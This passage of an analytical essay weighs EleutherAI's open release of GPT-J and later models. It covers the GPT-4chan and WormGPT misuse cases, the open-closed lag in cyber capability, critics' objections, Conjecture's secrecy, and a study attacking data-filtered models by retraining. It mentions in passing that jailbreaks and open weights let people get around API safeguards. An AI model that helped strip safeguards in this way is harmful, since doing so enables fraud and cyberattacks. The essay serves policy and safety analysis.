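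In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the page for Kilcher's model, KCramer asked why he had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, argued that people should have to register and describe their research before downloading the model, as they do for some medical datasets. Kilcher asked for an example of a concrete harm that would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words. Hugging Face's chief executive called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", and the company quickly released a feature to restrict access. It later disabled downloads, but by then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

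Kilcher also offered a scientific defence, saying in the video that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). The Gradient points out that the model did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the truthfulness test. Its small advantage over GPT-J probably came from forgetting common misconceptions and answering more randomly.

Kilcher's challenge is a fair way to judge GPT-4chan, but it does little to defend EleutherAI's release of GPT-J, because GPT-J is one of the alternatives. That defense depends on what Kilcher could have done without GPT-J. He could probably have done something similar but cruder with GPT-2, which was already public, so GPT-J likely added some fluency to a nasty prank. The Gradient replied to Kilcher that a ready-made model saves work for anyone who wants a hate-speech bot. This seems right, though Kilcher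 also noted that most websites would have blocked the bots' method of posting.

### WormGPT

In the summer of 2023, a seller on a hacking forum began advertising WormGPT, a chatbot for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, identified the seller as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, and interviewed him. Morais said WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch and had about 200 paying customers. He also said it was no different from "any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).

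The claim that WormGPT ran on GPT-J comes from the man selling it, who declined to go into detail. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid for WormGPT as part of *Malla*, their study of 212 malicious AI services and projects, but never got access, so they couldn't check which model it used. They found that its cryptocurrency addresses had received 84 payments worth $28,325 in less than two months. That is a decent income for a programmer in their twenties, but very little by the standards of cybercrime.

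Most competing services didn't need open weights. Lin and colleagues found that BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT called older OpenAI models through the API. These services abused OpenAI's models more often than any other company's. Later sellers reused the WormGPT name for products built on very different models. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* describes one based on Grok, a model its owner offered through an API, and another based on Mixtral, whose weights are public.

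This is good evidence for EleutherAI's view that criminals would find another way. But there is also some evidence against it. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. Nobody can switch off GPT-J in the same way. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here—And Anyone Can Subscribe* reports that criminals turned to GPT-J because jailbreaks were becoming less reliable. If so, the API's safeguards had some effect, and open weights were a way around them.

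It is unclear how much crime any of this caused. Sophos, a security company, looked through four criminal forums and found a lot of scepticism, including complaints that some of these products were scams. Experts who spoke to Scientific American thought AI mostly let criminals run more of the scams they already knew.

GPT-4chan and WormGPT both came from people who could never have trained a GPT-3, so the group that withholding might stop exists. The harm traced to them is small, which fits EleutherAI's guess that such people account for very little of the total. But both cases became known because their makers wanted publicity, and someone quietly using GPT-J to write phishing emails would leave no record. There is also no comparable count of harm by well-funded actors, so the share in the worked example is still unknown.

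### Four to seven months

Strong models reach the public much faster now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a cyber lag of four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

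So a developer that withholds a model today delays the spread of its capabilities by less time than OpenAI did with GPT-3, and in that respect EleutherAI's argument has become stronger. But the delay is short because a handful of rich companies choose to publish their weights, not because almost anyone can train a frontier model. One company acting alone may well be unable to keep a capability from spreading. If all the companies near the frontier held back, people without their resources would have to wait much longer.

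The total harm from releasing a model, and the share of it that withholding could prevent, are also probably larger than they were in 2021, because a model that can do skilled work gives much more help to people who lack the skill. GPT-J could help a criminal write mediocre phishing emails. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

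That makes a few months of delay more valuable. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar without safeguards. It calls the release of dangerous capabilities a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Defenders can use open models too, and Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, the head of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

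EleutherAI's exception for a "truly unprecedentedly large model" implies a rule that still makes some sense: release only what others have already built. This was reasonable for a copy of GPT-3 in 2021, which could have done little that GPT-3 couldn't. For the cyber models of 2026, the rule would let a developer openly release a capability as soon as a rival had it behind an API, and defenders would lose their head start of a few months.

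## How critics responded and how the group's position changed

The surviving versions of EleutherAI's FAQ don't discuss danger, so people responded instead to the 2021 statement, the models, or what the founders did next. A later literature deals with open release in general. Two objections apply to the decision as a whole, namely that publishing models speeds up AI progress and that it sets a bad precedent for people with more dangerous models.

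### "Far behind the frontier"

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Räuker posted a survey of views on acceleration on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. They defined acceleration loosely as anything that brings transformative AI closer, and looked mainly at cases where safety work accidentally makes AI more capable. They quoted EleutherAI's line that OpenAI did over 99% of the damage by publishing its paper, but drew the more cautious conclusion that if showing something is feasible causes most of the harm, then any state-of-the-art result is hazardous information, even from a safety team.

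They also compared testing safety techniques on ever more powerful models to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. That comparison fits a frontier lab better than it fits EleutherAI, which was copying a kind of model that already existed.

A member of EleutherAI replied in the comments that the group's models were "far behind the frontier" and so contributed very little to progress towards AGI. The member also saw a significant chance that any alignment research useful for AGI would need large language models. Another participant agreed that open models help safety research, but asked how far people should go in opening up closed models for that purpose, since careless researchers benefit too.

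For GPT-NeoX-20B, the member's answer is convincing. Black and colleagues noted in their February 2022 draft that other developers had already trained models of up to 530 billion parameters, more than 26 times as many. Cottier's estimate for much larger open models also suggests a very small effect. But this defence would no longer hold if the group caught up with other developers, and it had originally planned to match GPT-3.

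The February draft has a fuller version of the argument. Black and colleagues wrote that alignment research lagged far behind capabilities research and probably wouldn't catch up at current rates. Since it seemed infeasible to stop all capabilities research, they reasoned, people should do work that advances alignment more than capabilities. This is sensible, but slowing capabilities research can still be worthwhile even if it can't be stopped. If alignment researchers are working to a deadline, as Black and colleagues wrote, a few extra months are worth having.

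Leahy gave a blunter reply in an interview that year. He thought people who blamed EleutherAI for drawing attention to large models were suffering from hindsight bias. In his view, everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already knew about scaling, and only the alignment community had missed it.

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 post by two anonymous authors, argues that EleutherAI intensified the race between AI companies by helping to create Stability AI, which raised $100 million and became known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. This argument about acceleration doesn't depend on how good EleutherAI's models were. As the authors understand it, Stability's founder was active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of the company's first team there. They also report that Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, had privately warned Leahy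 that an open-source collective would be hard to control.

This is a stronger objection than the one about weights, since a group can stay well behind the frontier and still bring people and money into the field. It is less clear how much this mattered. The critics who raised it say that, to their knowledge, Stability hadn't made much algorithmic progress, so the company probably added more competition than new methods.

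### The GPT-2 copy that Leahy kept back

Leahy had once accepted the objection about precedent. In 2019, while OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2, Leahy, then a student, trained a copy of the same size in about a week. He announced that he would release it and asked for arguments against doing so.

The plan didn't change after an hour's conversation with people at OpenAI, but it did after a later one with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation. Shlegeris argued that even if this model was harmless, someone would one day copy a dangerous one, and by then people should be in the habit of cooperating when a developer holds something back. Leahy called the decision "mostly symbolic" and described it as a signal of good faith.

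It was symbolic partly because the copy was bad. In an *Addendum* on the model's quality, Leahy reported its perplexity on three standard collections of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word, so lower is better.

| Test text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

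Leahy admitted to "several rookie mistakes" in the original evaluation, such as letting training text get into the test data. He doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. At first, this made him more inclined to release it, but he still withheld it because someone might save computing time by using it as the starting point for a better model, and because releasing it would undercut the message.

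Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much credit Leahy deserved for withholding his model. One was delighted that he had avoided the "unilateralist's curse", a problem described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if nearly everyone else thinks it's a mistake. Another commenter pointed out that Leahy gave up very little by withholding a model that didn't work, and got to feel part of history. A third thought he should have emailed OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum.

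A year later Leahy helped start a project to copy GPT-3, which OpenAI was also withholding, and give it away. OpenAI had by then released the full GPT-2, but the argument that persuaded Leahy in 2019 applied equally to GPT-3, because it was about supporting a habit of restraint and didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. So when EleutherAI argued in 2021 that models of GPT-3's size weren't catastrophically dangerous, it was answering a different objection.

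The group's best reply is that it never recommended releasing everything. Leahy said in 2022 that its policy had always been that, for specific reasons, "this specific thing should be open". Black and colleagues wrote in the February draft that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and urged anyone else with a powerful model to think carefully about what to release, how and when.

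But people copy a group's actions more readily than its caveats. In the same interview, Leahy mentioned other open-source groups, some of which had split off from EleutherAI, that did believe in releasing everything. "I strongly disagree with them," he said. These groups are decent evidence that the worry about precedent was justified, although some might have formed without EleutherAI's example.

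### A commenter's attempt to add it up

Leahy's interviewer defended EleutherAI in the comments on the interview. Once the volunteers had spent months working on a GPT-3 copy, the interviewer asked, "what choice do you even have? Delete the server?" Another commenter replied that this was a good description of how people drift into catastrophic risks. That description also fits the group's early promise to CoreWeave to publish the weights.

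The interviewer then estimated the group's effect on the chances of aligning AI, on a scale where −1 equals the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper. The ranges are 80% intervals, and the last column shows the middle of each range.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Interviewer's guess | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Models it might publish in future | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
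| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Making researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.06 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 to 1 | 0.63 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.60 |
| A place where both communities talk | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in current AI methods | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.30 |

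Adding the ends of the ranges gives −1 to 3.275, which the interviewer called "plausibly net good" while admitting that probabilities can't be added this way. This method overstates the uncertainty. If the guesses were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the 80% interval for the total would be about 0.3 to 2.0. They probably aren't independent, since one person made them all just after talking to Leahy for three hours.

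The midpoints for everything the group published or might publish add up to −0.9, and all the large benefits come from the people it brought together. So even this sympathetic estimate suggests that EleutherAI's releases did more harm than good, although the group did good as a community.

But the two are hard to separate. Leahy said several professors had come to EleutherAI because of their interest in scaling and left convinced that alignment mattered. The group might not have attracted them without models to work on. He also credited much of his own expertise to building the models and "staring at them really hard", although people can learn from building a model without publishing it.

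### Two defences of one model

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* set only one explicit limit, on releasing unprecedentedly large models. Its example was a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and far beyond what the volunteers could realistically build. The limit showed that the group thought some models should stay private, but it did not help them decide whether to release the models they could build.

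The February 2022 draft of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper is more useful on this point because it gives reasons for release that might not apply to a different model. One is that the model "significantly trails the state of the art". A group that took this reason seriously would have to stop releasing models long before they reached a quadrillion parameters.

Black and colleagues also wrote in the draft that transformative AI was approaching and would cause catastrophic damage if it didn't share human values. They presented the release mainly as a way to help people working on alignment.

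In the main text of the April version, Black and colleagues defend the same release on two grounds: access for "ethics and alignment researchers" will prevent harm, and giving access only to governments and companies won't. They reduce their discussion of acceleration to one sentence, saying that the benefits outweigh that risk. They find it "curious" that opponents of release propose to stop other people from using large language models but not to stop using the models themselves, and they don't think anyone should take that position seriously.

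Both versions say in the introduction that keeping weights private is "insufficient to prevent misuse". The April version adds that companies and governments rich enough to train a model are "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual. The argument in the 2021 statement depended on this claim but didn't include it. If the claim is true, the most dangerous actors would mostly be ones that withholding weights can't stop.

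Black and colleagues offer no evidence for this, and they compare one company with one individual. There are vastly more individuals than companies, and the worrying ones aren't a random sample. Giving everyone a model also doesn't keep it from a government that plans to misuse it. The argument works better as one about power, since it is reasonable to object when a few companies decide that only they can be trusted with a technology. But it's also consistent to think that something is safer when few people have it, as most people think about dangerous viruses.

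The two versions don't contradict each other, and the emphasis may have changed to reach a wider readership. Someone who mainly cares about bias or corporate power can accept the April argument without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. But the April argument sets no obvious limit on which models to release. Being behind the frontier is a reason that eventually stops applying, whereas distrust of companies and governments applies just as much to the most powerful model in the world.

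### Non-disclosure by default

By the spring of 2022, Leahy and Sid Black had taken the opposite position. With Gabriel Alfour, they had founded Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London that kept its research private by default. It would publish models only case by case, after consulting outside alignment researchers. Leahy compared the policy to a seat belt. He expected to publish most of the company's interpretability work, but wanted time to think first because nobody can take back a published idea.

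Asked about the contrast, Leahy wrote that EleutherAI "never actually had a policy of always releasing everything". For example, he said it would not release an unprecedentedly large model or one that surpassed the state of the art. The 2021 statement supports the part about unprecedentedly large models but doesn't mention the state of the art. Leahy's stricter rule is closer to the reasoning in the February draft.

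Leahy also said that EleutherAI had discovered at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The group later published it. This would be good evidence of restraint, but it rests on Leahy's word. He conceded that secrets are hard to keep in a community as open as EleutherAI's.

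*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* lists the change among its reasons to doubt Leahy's trustworthiness. In the comments, the authors said he had gone from one extreme to the other without substantial new evidence. One reader called this a poor criticism because it punishes people for changing their minds in public. Leahy is right that the group had never promised to release everything, but the critics are also right that the default had changed. EleutherAI worked in public unless it had a reason for secrecy, whereas Conjecture kept its work secret unless it had a reason to publish. The authors also worried that the secrecy concentrated power in the chief executive, the only person with access to every private project.

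Leahy's reasons for secrecy are harder to reconcile with the old argument for release than the policy itself is. He thought a lot of alignment work on current models necessarily makes them more capable, since a model that is better at doing what you want is usually more powerful. But the February draft, which he co-wrote, defended the release by arguing that it would help alignment more than capabilities. If alignment and capabilities are so closely linked, it's much harder to know whether a release helps alignment more.

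Leahy stood by EleutherAI's releases in these exchanges. In 2022 he said that publishing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", but that he didn't think it was. After stepping down as the group's leader, he repeated that releasing models of that size and strength had been right in those circumstances.

His public work since then has been about whether anyone should build much stronger systems. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Conjecture began to wind down in March 2026, and Leahy is now US executive director of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. Since he wants governments to stop the development of such systems, he presumably also opposes releasing their weights.

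### The general case against open release

By 2023 the debate had moved on from EleutherAI's models to much stronger ones. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argue in *Open Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models will probably be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Seger also discusses the paper in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*. One reason for caution is that safeguards are easy to remove and a release is permanent. The usual defence of open-source software, that outsiders find and fix flaws, applies less well to models, because their flaws are harder to fix and nobody can make users install the corrected version. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has benefits, but think developers can get many of them in other ways, such as giving outside researchers and auditors special access.

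This argument doesn't imply that releasing GPT-J was wrong, and EleutherAI had accepted its basic form in 2021, when it said it would keep a big enough model private. The disagreement is over which models should be kept private and whether limited access, which tends to favour researchers with money and connections, is a good substitute for open release.

### Filtering the data instead of withholding the model

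EleutherAI still publishes weights, but it now treats the dangers of open models as its responsibility too. The clearest example is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of filtered training data that some EleutherAI researchers co-wrote.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. They then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities.

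The project is a large concession by EleutherAI, which in 2021 had called it futile to keep this technology from bad actors, because filtering is also a way of withholding something. The filtered information remains available elsewhere, and an attacker can still supply it in the prompt. Filtering is therefore worth using only if making things harder for less skilled attackers prevents some harm, a possibility to which EleutherAI had given little weight in its 2021 statement.

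EleutherAI still believes that outsiders should have the weights, and it has kept some of its argument for that. Nobody can test this kind of filtering through an API, because testing it requires control over the training data from the start and freedom to attack the finished model. The project also offers developers a way to release a model while leaving out some of what they could have taught it, an option the 2021 statement didn't consider.

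Filtering is most promising where the harm depends on specialised knowledge that a model wouldn't learn elsewhere. It would probably do little against propaganda or harassment like GPT-4chan's, which don't require such knowledge.
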